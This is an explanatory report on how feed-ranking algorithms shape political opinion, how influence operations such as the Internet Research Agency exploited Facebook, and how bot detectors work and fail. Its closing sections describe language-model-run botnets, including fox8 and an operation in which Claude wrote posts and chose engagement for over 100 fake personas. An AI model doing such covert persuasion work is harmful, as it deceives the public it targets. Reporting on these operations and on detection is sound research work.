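The first row is an average score for how much people prioritised issues important to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The other rows are the shares of people who held a particular view about the criminal investigations of Donald Trump or about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on all three outcomes, but switching it off had none. Neither switch detectably changed partisanship or affective polarisation.

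The effects of switching on the algorithmic feed are fairly large for a seven-week period, but the estimates are imprecise. The 5.5-point effect on views of the Trump investigations is equivalent to about 32 of the 580 people who switched, and its confidence interval runs from less than one point to more than ten. Testing many outcomes also makes it more likely that some will look significant by chance, so Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. A result that large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.004).

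Most of the change appeared to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The sample was too small to compare these groups reliably.

All of these figures are intention-to-treat estimates, which compare people by the feed the researchers assigned them, whether or not they used it. Comparing only the people who used their assigned feed would lose the benefit of random assignment, since they may differ from those who didn't. But including people who ignored their assignment makes the measured effect smaller.

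In the final survey, 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. If the other 15% of each group had used the opposite feed throughout, the groups would have differed by only 70 percentage points in actual use (85% versus 15%). A 5.5-point effect would then correspond to about 8 points (5.5 ÷ 0.70) among people who followed their assignment. That adjustment is small compared with the uncertainty in the original figure, and Gauthier and colleagues describe their adjusted estimates as very similar to the unadjusted ones.

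About 22% of participants dropped out. This could have distorted the results if, for instance, liberals who disliked the algorithmic feed quit, leaving a more conservative group behind. Dropout rates for the two assigned feeds were almost identical, but people who had to switch feeds quit slightly more often than those who did not (22.7% against 20.9%). The researchers calculated how much the results could change if the extra dropouts had held unusually extreme views, and concluded that dropouts did not explain the findings.

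### Why switching off had no effect

The difference between the effects of switching feed ranking on and switching it off is probably not due to chance. If switching it off had reversed the effect of switching it on, the combined index would have fallen by about 0.12 standard deviations. Instead it rose by 0.017, and the published figures imply a margin of error of about ±0.045. This rules out a reversal of even half the size.

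Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm shows people accounts that they then follow and continue to see in a chronological feed. They tested parts of this explanation with data from participants who installed a browser extension or shared their account names.

The algorithmic feed contained more posts from political activists than the chronological feed (27.3% versus 21.5%) and far fewer from news organisations (11.3% versus 26.7%). People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of conservative activists. They did not become more likely to follow liberal activists, although the algorithm promoted them about as much as conservative ones. The change in whom people followed therefore also depended on how they responded to what the feed promoted.

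By the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm than in the feeds of those who had never switched. Those posts would have stayed in their feeds if they had turned the algorithm off. Among long-term users of the algorithm, switching it off did not significantly change the political leaning of the accounts they followed.

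The opinion data also fit the possibility that new users of the algorithm caught up with people it had already influenced. After seven weeks, 40.9% of the people who had switched to the algorithm held anti-Zelensky views, compared with 41.0% of long-term users who stayed on it. The two groups' scores for Republican priorities were also close (42.5% and 43.3%).

But nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the evidence that its effects last comes from comparing different people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for serious news. The difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off remained after adjusting for such characteristics, but the researchers acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could affect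 both which feed people chose and how they reacted to a new one.

The experiment also did not randomly vary whom people followed. The newly followed accounts may have changed people's opinions. Alternatively, the algorithmic feed may have persuaded people directly, with the new follows as a by-product, and their opinions could have lasted after they stopped seeing the posts that persuaded them. The evidence that the algorithm changed whom people followed is therefore stronger than the evidence that the new follows made their opinions last.

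### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching people between feeds changes many things at once, so it can't show which kinds of post affect them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed the position of only one kind of post. Their experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, used a browser extension to rearrange the For You feed as participants opened X. The extension avoided the need for the company's cooperation, which, as CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) notes, experiments on real platforms usually require but rarely get.

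A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The extension treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of these attitudes. These posts made up about 11% of participants' feeds before the experiment changed anything.

The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer in the summer of 2024. After three days with their normal feeds, they spent a week in one of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In the first, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, and exposure to them fell by 91%. In the second, it added hostile posts that matched the user's politics, and exposure rose by 23%.

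People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Seeing fewer hostile posts also made people less angry and sad while using X, but this effect was no longer detectable in the survey after the experiment.

Surprisingly, a 91% reduction and a 23% increase had effects of about the same size. The added posts may have been especially provocative because they matched the user's politics, or a few such posts may matter as much as many. But both confidence intervals are so wide that the true effects could differ considerably, which makes the direction of the results more reliable than their size.

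The week-long experiment did not show whether the effect lasts. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Depending on the version, their browser extension promoted constructive posts, replaced some political posts or added news. The analysis covered 9,386 people, including a control group whose feeds did not change.

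In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the alternative rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party by about 1.5 degrees on average. Part of the change came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect of similar size, but they measured only feelings about the other party.

The six-month result makes it less likely that the effect of hostile posts disappears once people get used to a new feed. It is not conclusive, because the combined effect on polarisation was only 0.027 standard deviations and polarisation was one of ten main outcomes. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, although the researchers found no sign that this biased the comparison. Only two versions of the feed had individually significant effects on polarisation. One promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones,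 and the other added news from a range of sources.

### Whether the results conflict

In both the Meta study and the experiment on X, switching users from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one did not detectably change their political attitudes. The new finding on X comes from people who started using the algorithmic feed, a group the Meta study did not include. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the two studies complement rather than contradict each other.

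Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the Meta result could be explained if users were still following accounts the algorithm had led them to. They point to an experiment in which people who left Facebook altogether in 2018 became less polarised. Leaving removes the accounts people follow as well as the ranking, so it might have an effect even when changing the feed does not. But it also removes everything else about Facebook, including arguments with relatives, so the experiment doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect or show that it was once like the one on X.

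Piccardi and colleagues found a change in affective polarisation, while the other two studies did not. The interventions differed as much as the results. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all the posts most likely to create hostility. A chronological feed on Facebook reduced uncivil content but increased political and untrustworthy content, and these changes could have had opposite effects on users' feelings. On X, switching feeds changed the conservative share of political posts by only about 2.5 percentage points.

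Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked Twitter users how they felt after reading particular tweets. Tweets that the engagement-based algorithm selected made people feel better about their own political side and worse about the other than tweets from a chronological feed did. This supports the idea that ranking can affect feelings about parties, at least briefly. Such feelings may fade before a survey weeks later, so the result is compatible with the lack of a lasting effect on Facebook.

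Feed ranking can probably change some political opinions by a few percentage points, but party loyalty is probably harder to change. The finding that policy views shifted on X is based on 1,206 participants, so it still needs to be replicated with more people who start on the chronological feed.

### Other platforms and other years

X's algorithm promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones in 2023, and opinions moved in the same direction. The same might not happen in a country where left-wing accounts attract more engagement. The 2023 figures also don't describe X today, because the experiment took place before Musk endorsed Trump and before X rebuilt its ranking. The company could change the ranking again during any future study without telling the researchers.

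Similar ranking changes can also have different effects on different platforms. When Stray and colleagues applied their alternative rankings, people spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X. The proposed explanation for the lasting effect on X may apply less well to TikTok, where the algorithm selects nearly everything users see and following an account matters less. Viewing history might have a similar lasting influence on TikTok, but the experiments on X did not test this.

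All of these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stayed the same. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, politicians and activists might write different posts to suit it, and users would see those posts whichever feed they chose. The experiments can't measure this effect by comparing individuals, which is why *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials are poorly suited to outcomes such as the polarisation of a whole society.

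Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to have greater benefits if a platform adopted them for everyone, because less polarised users would share less polarising content and creators would have a reason to be more constructive. That is plausible, but creators might also learn to imitate whatever the new ranking promotes. Journalists and politicians use X heavily, so changing which posts do well there could also affect the news that reaches people who never open the app.

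## How propagandists exploited ranking in three Facebook cases

The first step in judging whether ranking helped an influence operation is to ask how people came to see the posts. As with the video attacking James Talarico, a large audience alone is not evidence that it did.

Bought reach is the audience an operator pays for through advertisements. Followed reach is the audience that follows the operator's page or account. Recommended reach is the audience the recommender system adds by showing the operator's posts to people who do not follow the page or account.

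Posts that friends share are harder to classify, because someone who sees a page's post this way follows the friend but not the page, and ranking still determines how high the share appears in the feed. Ranking also affects how many of a page's own followers see its posts. The average American Facebook user liked 178 pages in 2017 and did not see every update from them, according to *Testimony of Colin Stretch* (2017), the statement Facebook's general counsel gave to the US Senate.

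An ad can also win a page followers, whose comments and shares can then lead the recommender system to show the page's posts to people who don't follow it.

### The Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency (IRA), a St Petersburg company funded by the Russian businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, ran accounts and pages posing as Americans. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* concluded that the company acted at the Kremlin's direction, although President Vladimir Putin denied knowing about the operation.

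The IRA had hundreds of employees. By July 2016 more than 80 of them worked on its "translator project", which targeted Americans, according to the Grand Jury for the District of Columbia's *Indictment* (2018). They worked day and night shifts to match American time zones and used lists of American holidays to make their personas' activity more convincing. Managers tracked how many comments, likes and reposts the work attracted.

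One former employee, Ludmila Savchuk, said she had to write five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments on colleagues' posts per shift. Such comments might help a post rise on a platform that ranks posts by predicted replies. But her account does not show that they did, or that the American team had the same quota.

The pages took both sides of American disputes. "Stop A.I.", short for "Stop All Invaders", opposed illegal immigration, while "Blacktivist" posted about police brutality and African American culture. These two pages received about 23.7 million likes, shares, comments and other reactions, nearly a third of the 76.5 million that IRA pages received on Facebook. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the IRA targeted no group of Americans more than African Americans.

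Early press coverage focused on the IRA's ads, but the IRA spent only about $100,000 on nearly 3,400 ads over two years. Half of them cost less than $3 each, and about a quarter were never shown to anyone. Over roughly the same period, the IRA published more than 61,500 unpaid posts on Facebook and 116,000 on Instagram.

The committee contrasted the ad spending with the IRA's operating costs of about $1.25 million a month. That comparison exaggerates the difference because, as the grand jury explained, the monthly budget covered Project Lakhta, a larger operation that also targeted audiences in Russia and other countries.

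The ads were probably more useful than their cost suggests, because some of them encouraged people to follow IRA pages, which could then reach those people for free. Ads could also draw people to demonstrations. In May 2016 the IRA spent $200 promoting two opposing demonstrations at the same time outside an Islamic centre in Houston. One of its pages, "Heart of Texas", called for a protest against Islam, and another, "United Muslims of America", called for a rally in support. People came to both, and the two groups ended up shouting at each other.

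### What the "126 million people" figure means

The best-known number from this case is Facebook's estimate that the IRA's pages may have reached 126 million people. It is one of several figures for the American audience between 2015 and 2017:

| People | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| 3.3 million | Followers of IRA pages on Facebook |
| 11.4 million | People who saw at least one IRA ad |
| 29 million | People whose feeds contained posts directly from IRA pages |
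| 126 million | People whose feeds may have contained a page's posts, directly or because of other users' activity |
| 150 million | People whom IRA content may have reached on Facebook or Instagram |

The groups overlap, so the figures cannot be added. The 150 million figure comes from a letter to Facebook published by the Office of Senator Susan Collins.

Facebook got from 29 million to 126 million by estimating how many more people might have received the posts after other users liked or shared them or followed the pages. The estimate covers January 2015 to August 2017, so it includes people who received their first IRA post after the 2016 election. Stretch gave no separate figure for posts before the election, but 56% of the ads' appearances on screen came after it.

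People also may not have read every IRA post that appeared in their feeds. Stretch estimated that IRA content made up about one in 23,000 items in Americans' feeds, which contained over 33 trillion items in total. That is about 1.4 billion IRA items, or roughly 11 for each of the 126 million people over more than two years. The average user's feed contained about 220 items a day.

The average of 11 probably hides large differences. Someone who followed several IRA pages could have received hundreds of posts, while someone whose cousin once shared an IRA meme might have received only that one. Neither number measures whether the posts changed any votes. Researchers later tested that with data on Twitter users.

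### The recommender's part in the Russian campaign

The public figures suggest that many people received IRA posts without following a page or seeing an ad. Even if the 29 million direct recipients included all 3.3 million followers and all 11.4 million people who saw an ad, with no overlap, 14.3 million people would have done neither.

Recommendations could explain how the posts reached them, but this is only a rough calculation. The follower count comes from 81 of the roughly 120 pages, and some people may have followed a page and later unfollowed it. "Directly" might also include posts that appeared because a friend had commented on them.

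Senator Susan Collins asked Facebook whether its recommender had ever suggested IRA content to users. The company answered that "This happened in some cases", when people followed similar pages. The Senate Intelligence Committee cited this answer to support its finding that IRA operatives "took advantage of" the recommendation algorithm.

The answer supports only the claim that Facebook recommended the pages, not that the IRA manipulated the algorithm. The algorithm might have recommended a genuine page with similar followers just as often. The committee wrote that the IRA used Facebook "exactly as it was engineered to be used". Outsiders can't calculate how much reach the recommendations added without knowing how often Facebook made them.

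Facebook built a tool that told users whether they had liked or shared IRA content, but Collins and her fellow senator Jack Reed complained that it did not tell them whether they had merely viewed it. The tool therefore left out the people for whom the recommender's role mattered most.

Instagram may have been more important to the campaign than Facebook. IRA posts there received 187 million engagements, more than twice as many as on Facebook. The company estimated that the Instagram posts reached only 20 million users, but researchers who advised the committee thought that estimate was too low.

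Stretch called the interference "reprehensible" and an abuse of Facebook through fake accounts. He stressed that IRA posts were a tiny fraction of what users saw, and promised more ad reviewers, stricter rules for political advertisers and better detection of fake accounts. None of these measures changed how Facebook ranked posts from pages it had not yet caught.

### Myanmar

In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign of violence that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission called for senior military officials to be investigated and prosecuted for genocide and other crimes. Radio Free Asia's *Facebook contributed to abuses against Myanmar's Rohingya* reports that the mission also described the role of social media as "significant". The mission noted that Facebook was the internet for most users in Myanmar.

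The New York Times reported in October 2018 that as many as 700 people had worked on the Myanmar military's covert Facebook operation. They built audiences with pages about celebrities and other popular subjects, and later used the pages to spread propaganda and hatred of Muslims.

Two months before that report, Facebook had removed 18 accounts and 52 pages with almost 12 million followers. The company said the military had used seemingly independent news and opinion pages to push its messages covertly. Not all of the 12 million followed covert pages, because Facebook also removed pages that the military ran openly. The figure is good evidence of a large following, but Facebook did not release figures on how many other people its recommender had reached with this content.

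Facebook had also commissioned a human-rights assessment from the consultancy BSR, and published it in November 2018. BSR found that the company had not done enough to prevent people from using Facebook to incite violence. Facebook responded that it "can and should do more", as quoted in The Diplomat's *Meta Should Pay Reparations to Rohingya Refugees, Rights Group Says* (2022). Facebook thus admitted failing to keep harmful content off the platform, but did not address whether its own systems had helped to spread it.

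Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) argued that Facebook's algorithms "proactively amplified and promoted" content that incited violence against the Rohingya, and that the company "knew or should have known" about it. On this view, the company could be responsible even if nobody there wanted to promote hatred.

Much of Amnesty's argument depends on how Facebook worked in general. The feed favoured posts likely to attract engagement, and hateful posts often attracted a lot of it, so ranking would have spread anti-Rohingya posts further than a feed that ignored engagement. This inference is reasonable, but it can't be used to estimate how much further the posts spread, and it assumes that users in Myanmar reacted strongly to them.

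Amnesty also had some evidence from Myanmar itself. In 2014 Facebook gave users stickers with messages against hate speech to post in response to hateful content. Activists noticed that the stickers seemed to make the content spread further, apparently because the algorithm treated them as a sign of interest.

The other evidence is an internal company document about a video of Ashin Wirathu, a Buddhist monk who campaigned against Muslims. More than 70% of the video's views came from "chaining", in which Facebook suggests another video to someone who has just watched one. But the video circulated after Facebook banned Wirathu in 2018, and the stickers date from 2014, so neither example measures how much ranking helped the military's pages between 2016 and 2018.

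The connection between the posts and the killings is also partly inferred. Fortune (2022) quotes a man who recalled nationalists escalating hatred on Facebook until people who had been close to the Rohingya turned against them. His account is evidence that the posts mattered, but he could not know whether his neighbours saw them through a recommendation, a friend or a page they followed. Hatred of the Rohingya also existed long before Facebook, and soldiers acting under orders did not need Facebook posts to prompt them. The UN mission called for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence.

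Facebook said for years that malicious people had misused a neutral platform and that its efforts to remove harmful content had fallen short, according to Fortune. Much of what Amnesty found is compatible with the claim of misuse, since malicious people can run pages that an algorithm then promotes. Facebook and Amnesty disagree mainly about whether the platform was neutral, because a formula that applies the same rule to every page can still favour hateful ones.

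### Pages run from Eastern Europe

The clearest figures on how many people Facebook's recommendations reached come from an internal report that Jeff Allen, then a senior data scientist at the company, wrote in October 2019. The report covered networks of pages that operators in Eastern Europe, mainly Kosovo and North Macedonia, ran for American audiences. Karen Hao made it public in a 2021 article in MIT Technology Review.

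Together, the pages reached 140 million Americans a month, 75% of whom had never followed any of them. Facebook estimated that the IRA reached 126 million people over more than two and a half years. The Eastern European networks had thousands of pages and the IRA had about 120, so these totals don't measure skill.

Salon's *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month on* (2021) reports Allen's finding that these operators ran the largest Facebook page for Black Americans, the largest for Christian Americans and the second largest for Native Americans. They also ran all 15 of the most popular Christian American pages. Allen wrote that, judging by their methods, the people behind the pages for Black Americans had "never had an interaction with an African American".

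Propagandists often copied posts that had already done well elsewhere and published them as their own. A system that ranks posts by expected engagement will tend to promote such posts whoever publishes them, so the propagandists hardly needed to know anything about their audience.

About 105 million of the 140 million people (75%) had never followed a page, while about 35 million had. Compared with a feed that showed the posts only to those 35 million, the amplification was 140 ÷ 35 − 1, or 300%. The amplification compared with a real chronological feed was probably lower, because that feed would also have shown the posts to people whose friends shared them, and might have reached followers from whom the ranking withheld the posts.

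Allen blamed Facebook for the propagandists' audience. "Instead of users choosing to receive content from these actors," Allen wrote, Facebook was choosing to give them "an enormous reach". Hao likewise attributes views by non-followers to the recommendation system. This may understate the role of friends, whose shares and comments can carry a post to people who do not follow the page. But Facebook chose how much weight to give those shares and comments, so Allen's criticism still holds.

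It is less clear whether the pages were political propaganda. Hao calls the operators "troll farms" and defines these as professional groups that post provocative content, "often propaganda". But the networks had joined Facebook programmes that paid publishers a share of advertising revenue, so many of the operators may only have wanted money. The case shows that people abroad could build a huge American audience under false pretences. The pages appealed to some of the same groups that the IRA had targeted, but this does not show that a government was using the audience.

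The 140 million figure comes from Allen's 2019 report and describes Facebook shortly before the 2020 campaign, although Sydney Business Insights places it in the run-up to the 2016 election. By 2019, Facebook had had two years to respond to the IRA.

Facebook replied that it was already investigating these networks when Allen wrote the report, and that it had since created teams and policies to address them and acted against many inauthentic groups. Some of the pages were still running in 2021. Allen objected not only to Facebook's failure to remove particular pages but also to the fact that "we have not fundamentally changed the way our platform operates". Removing a network ends its reach, but a ranking system that gave one copied post a large audience can do the same when another operator copies it.

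### Facebook's ranking since 2018

In January 2018, before Allen wrote the report, Facebook made a major change to its ranking and began to favour posts that it expected to start conversations among friends and family. According to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021, a like was worth one point, a share without added text five and a substantial comment 30.

The company intended this to reduce the role of pages and publishers. But a provocative page can also start conversations among friends, and the Eastern European networks reached their 140 million people nearly two years after the change.

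In late 2018, Facebook staff analyzed 14 publishers in "Does Facebook reward outrage" and found that people were more likely to click on the link in a post if the post had more negative comments, according to CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed*. This correlation can't show that ranking caused the clicks, since an infuriating headline may produce both the comments and the clicks. It does suggest that rewarding comments and clicks would help posts that make people angry. An employee wrote that "The mechanics of our platform are not neutral", a line that Amnesty later used in its argument about Myanmar.

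Facebook later weakened some of these rewards. It had once given an angry reaction five times the weight of a like, but by September 2020 it gave angry reactions no weight. In early 2021 it began reducing the amount of political content in the feed. The company also said it had permanently stopped recommending political groups, but Media Matters cites reporting by the news site The Markup in January and June 2021 that found these recommendations continued.

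In January 2025 Meta reversed its policy on political content. It announced that it would rank political posts from the people and pages a user follows like any other posts, using signals such as likes and viewing behaviour, and would recommend more political content to people who seemed to want it. Meta also said it would end its US fact-checking programme, under which Facebook had demoted posts that fact-checkers rated false.

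The new policy makes it easier for every political page to reach people through recommendations, including deceptive pages that Meta has not detected. Measuring how much such pages have gained would require figures like Allen's, which separate a page's followers from its other viewers.

Recommendations also fill more of the feed than they did when the IRA was active. In April 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that AI recommendations supplied about 30% of the posts in Facebook's feed, twice the share of a couple of years earlier.

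## Automated accounts, from simple bots to language models

An operator who wants to fake likes, replies or a trend needs many accounts and must decide how much of the work to automate. In a fully automated account, a program controls what is posted and when. In a partly automated account, which researchers sometimes call a "cyborg", a program does the routine posting and a person steps in when needed, for instance to answer a question. In a human-run persona account, like those of the IRA, a person writes everything.

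Researchers disagree about which of these accounts are bots. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts any account that software controls wholly or partly. *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) counts only fully automated accounts. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) reserves the term "social bot" for an automated account that poses as a person to manipulate opinion. A news agency's automatic headline feed is therefore a bot under the first definition but not a social bot under the third. None of the definitions covers personas run entirely by hand, so even a perfect bot detector would miss them.

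### How a bot classifier works

For years the standard tool for finding bots on Twitter was Botometer, which researchers at Indiana University built and originally called BotOrNot. *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022), an introduction by the tool's makers, reports that Botometer was handling about a quarter of a million queries a day by 2022.

Botometer collected an account's 200 most recent tweets and recent tweets that mentioned it. From these it calculated more than 1,000 numbers, called features. Some features came from the profile, such as the account's age and whether it still had the default picture. Others described the timing of its tweets, its network of contacts, or its text, such as the number of nouns and verbs.

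Yang and colleagues trained the program on accounts already labelled "bot" or "human". The fourth version used 14 collections of such accounts, which included about 37,600 bots. Nearly half of the bots came from a single collection of spam accounts. A collection named "political bots" supplied 62, and one of fake grassroots accounts supplied 505, so the program had few examples of the bots most relevant to the study of propaganda.

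The program learned a large set of rules from these examples, each of which uses a few features to classify an account as "bot" or "human". The program combines these classifications into a score between 0 and 1, which the website displayed on a scale from 0 to 5. An account with a score of 0.7 looks more like the training bots than an account with a score of 0.3 does, but it does not necessarily have a 70% chance of being a bot.

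Researchers who want to count bots have to choose a threshold score and treat every account above it as a bot. A lower threshold identifies more bots but also mislabels more people as bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser cite one study that used 0.43 and another that used 0.76.

When tested on its own labelled accounts, Botometer's fourth version gave a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen human about 99% of the time. Yang and colleagues warned that accuracy could fall for accounts unlike the training examples, including those that post in languages other than English.

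Botometer depended on data from Twitter, which ended free access for researchers in 2023. Since June 2024 the service, now called Botometer X, has supplied archived scores based on data collected before June 2023, according to *Botometer X Python API*, the documentation from Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media. Users can get new scores if they supply the data themselves, according to the university's *Botometer Pro Api*. The archive has no scores for accounts created after that data was collected, and an old score may be wrong for an account that has changed owners.

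Researchers still use Botometer scores. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination by Bots* (2026) used them to study 96,836 accounts that had endorsed cancer misinformation. A third of the accounts had no score, mostly because Twitter had suspended them or they no longer existed. Suspended accounts may well include the most obvious bots, so leaving them out could distort the comparison between bots and people.

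### Why half the flags can be wrong

Suppose that 5% of 10,000 accounts are bots, and that a detector catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of people. It flags 450 of the 500 bots, but also 475 of the 9,500 people, so only 49% of its 925 flags are correct. The detector makes few mistakes about either group, but people outnumber bots 19 to 1, so its 5% error rate among people produces about as many flags as its 90% success rate among bots.

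This is the base-rate problem. The same detector's flags become more or less reliable as the share of bots changes:

| Bots among 10,000 accounts | Bots flagged | People flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2,250 | 375 | 86% |
| 15% | 1,350 | 425 | 76% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |

The errors also inflate estimates of how common bots are. In the 5% example, the detector flags 9.25% of accounts, nearly twice the true share. A researcher who knows both error rates can correct for this:

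true share = (share flagged − share of people wrongly flagged) ÷ (share of bots caught − share of people wrongly flagged)

Here that gives (9.25 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 5%. Without the error rates, nobody can make the correction.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested Botometer's third version on 4,134 accounts, including members of the US Congress and the German parliament, self-declared bots, and accounts from Botometer's own training data. They adjusted the sample so that 15% of accounts were bots, and applied the strict threshold of 0.76. Only 59% of the flagged accounts were bots, and the tool missed about 80% of the bots. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 2.5% of the human accounts. When the human accounts belonged to German politicians, only 24% of the flagged accounts were bots.

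The scores also changed from day to day. Over three months, 27% of the self-declared bots crossed the 0.76 threshold at least once. A study might therefore count a different number of bots depending on the week it collected the scores.

Similar caution applies to a claim about the 2026 race for governor of Georgia. According to WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026), Cyabra, a company that looks for manipulation online, said that accounts it classified as inauthentic posted as many as one in four replies on X during periods such as debate week.

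That figure counts replies, so the relevant error rate is the share of genuine replies the company wrongly flagged. This could be much higher than the share of people it wrongly flagged, because people who post constantly are easy to mistake for bots. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of people, and they each write five times as many replies as other people, about 21% of genuine replies would come from wrongly flagged accounts. If the detector also caught 90% of inauthentic replies, a reported share of 25% would mean a true share of (25 − 21) ÷ (90 − 21), or about 6%. If it wrongly flagged only 5% of genuine replies, the true share would be about 24%.

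These error rates are invented, but they show that "one in four" could be nearly right or about four times too high. The figure is also for peak periods, and "inauthentic" accounts are not necessarily automated.

Cyabra found that hundreds of accounts showed signs of coordination, including posting within seconds of one another. This finding may be more informative, although people watching the same debate also tend to post at the same moments. The company did not establish who ran the accounts, which country they were in or why they attacked both candidates.

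### The dispute over bot studies

Gallwitz and Kreil argue that studies which count bots with Botometer are circular. The best score threshold for labeling an account a bot depends on how common bots are, which is what the studies are trying to measure. A researcher who expects many bots can choose a low threshold and find many. Botometer also offered a probability that adjusted for how rare bots are, but it assumed that 15% of accounts were bots. According to Gallwitz and Kreil, that estimate came from an earlier version of Botometer, and nobody had checked the results by hand.

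Gallwitz and Kreil also tested two published studies. One had concluded that 9.9% of the Twitter followers of German political parties were social bots during the 2017 election campaign. When they applied the same threshold in 2019, it flagged 51.8% of the followers as bots. They examined 109 of the flagged accounts by hand and found no bots. More than a fifth of these accounts had posted only one tweet, which was enough to give them a very high bot score.

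The other study had counted nearly 198,000 bots among accounts that tweeted about vaccines. Gallwitz and Kreil took a systematic sample of these and were able to examine 121 accounts. They judged that people ran 116 of them without automation, including a paediatrician in California and a medical student in Rwanda. The other five used some automation, but not to spread anti-vaccine claims. At least two accounts were in the original study only because they had retweeted a post about a sick dog that mentioned vaccinations.

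Gallwitz and Kreil concluded that the whole field was "fundamentally flawed" and that they had yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot. Yang and colleagues, who make Botometer, had already dismissed similar attacks, writing that some critics picked small sets of accounts with high error rates and used them to argue that no detection tool works. Cresci and colleagues, who include two of Botometer's makers, objected that Gallwitz and Kreil had tested a single tool, ignored methods that look at groups of accounts, and treated automatic news feeds as human.

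The reply is fair about the broad conclusion but does not show that the counts are reliable. Cresci and colleagues may be right that public figures are unusual Twitter users, but the vaccine sample came from a published study's own list of bots. They themselves recommend checking some of a detector's results by hand, and they call bot detection "nowhere near to being a solved problem".

Gallwitz and Kreil also go further than their own evidence when they conclude that the best guess for the number of social bots following the German parties is zero. Finding none in a sample of 109 is statistically compatible with up to about 2.7% of the flagged accounts being bots, or roughly 7,000 accounts. They did not check accounts that Botometer had rated as human, and 11 accounts in the vaccine sample had disappeared before they could look. Checking by hand also misses bots that convincingly imitate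 people.

### What language models changed

With older bots, an operator could cheaply make a thousand accounts post the same text, but had to pay writers to give each account a different one. A language model can produce a thousand versions of a message and reply to strangers in their own languages. If the operator stores each persona's age, job and opinions, the model can also keep the character consistent for months. Rajiv Garg, a professor at Emory University, told WSB-TV that such accounts can now send a message "for pennies".

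*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes an early example, "fox8", a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts exposed by its operator's mistakes. ChatGPT often began its refusals with "as an AI language model", and some bots posted the refusals as tweets. Yang and Menczer searched for the phrase and found 9,112 accounts, but in a sample of 100, about three-quarters probably belonged to people quoting or sharing ChatGPT's answers. They then noticed that some of the suspicious accounts linked to the same three websites, including fox8.news, and collected every account that did so.

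The fox8 accounts used selfies stolen from other sites, followed one another and posted original tweets, replies and retweets. They mostly promoted cryptocurrency, so they illustrate the technique rather than political propaganda. They averaged 74 followers each, about 14 of them other fox8 accounts. That suggests a small direct audience, but follower counts do not measure how many people saw the bots' replies under other people's tweets.

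Botometer caught almost none of these accounts at the usual threshold of 2.5 out of 5. Yang and Menczer also tried an OpenAI detector that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. They averaged its scores over each account's tweets, and it separated the fox8 bots from humans fairly well in a test set that was half bots. But at the threshold from that test, it flagged 815 of 1,986 random accounts (41%). They checked the 250 accounts with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the mistakes came from very short tweets, such as "thank you" and "amen".

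Fox8 is good evidence that people were using language models to run fake accounts by 2023. But operators can easily filter out the phrase that exposed it, so the network is a poor guide to how many such accounts existed or how careful their operators usually were.

### Campaigns that AI companies disclosed

The companies that run language models can see what the operators of these campaigns ask the models to do, which social media platforms cannot.

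A commercial operator with clients in several countries ran the most automated of the operations that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2025 and 2026. *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the operator used Anthropic's model Claude to run more than 100 persona accounts on X and Facebook. Claude wrote posts in the appropriate languages and determined whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a particular post. The campaigns resembled those of governments, but Anthropic could not confirm that any government was involved.

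The accounts "engaged with" tens of thousands of real ones, and none of their content went viral. That figure measures the operation's activity more than its reach, since a bot engages with a stranger by commenting on their post, even if nobody reads the comment. The operator wanted long-term contact and promoted moderate political views, so the lack of a viral post doesn't necessarily mean the operation failed.

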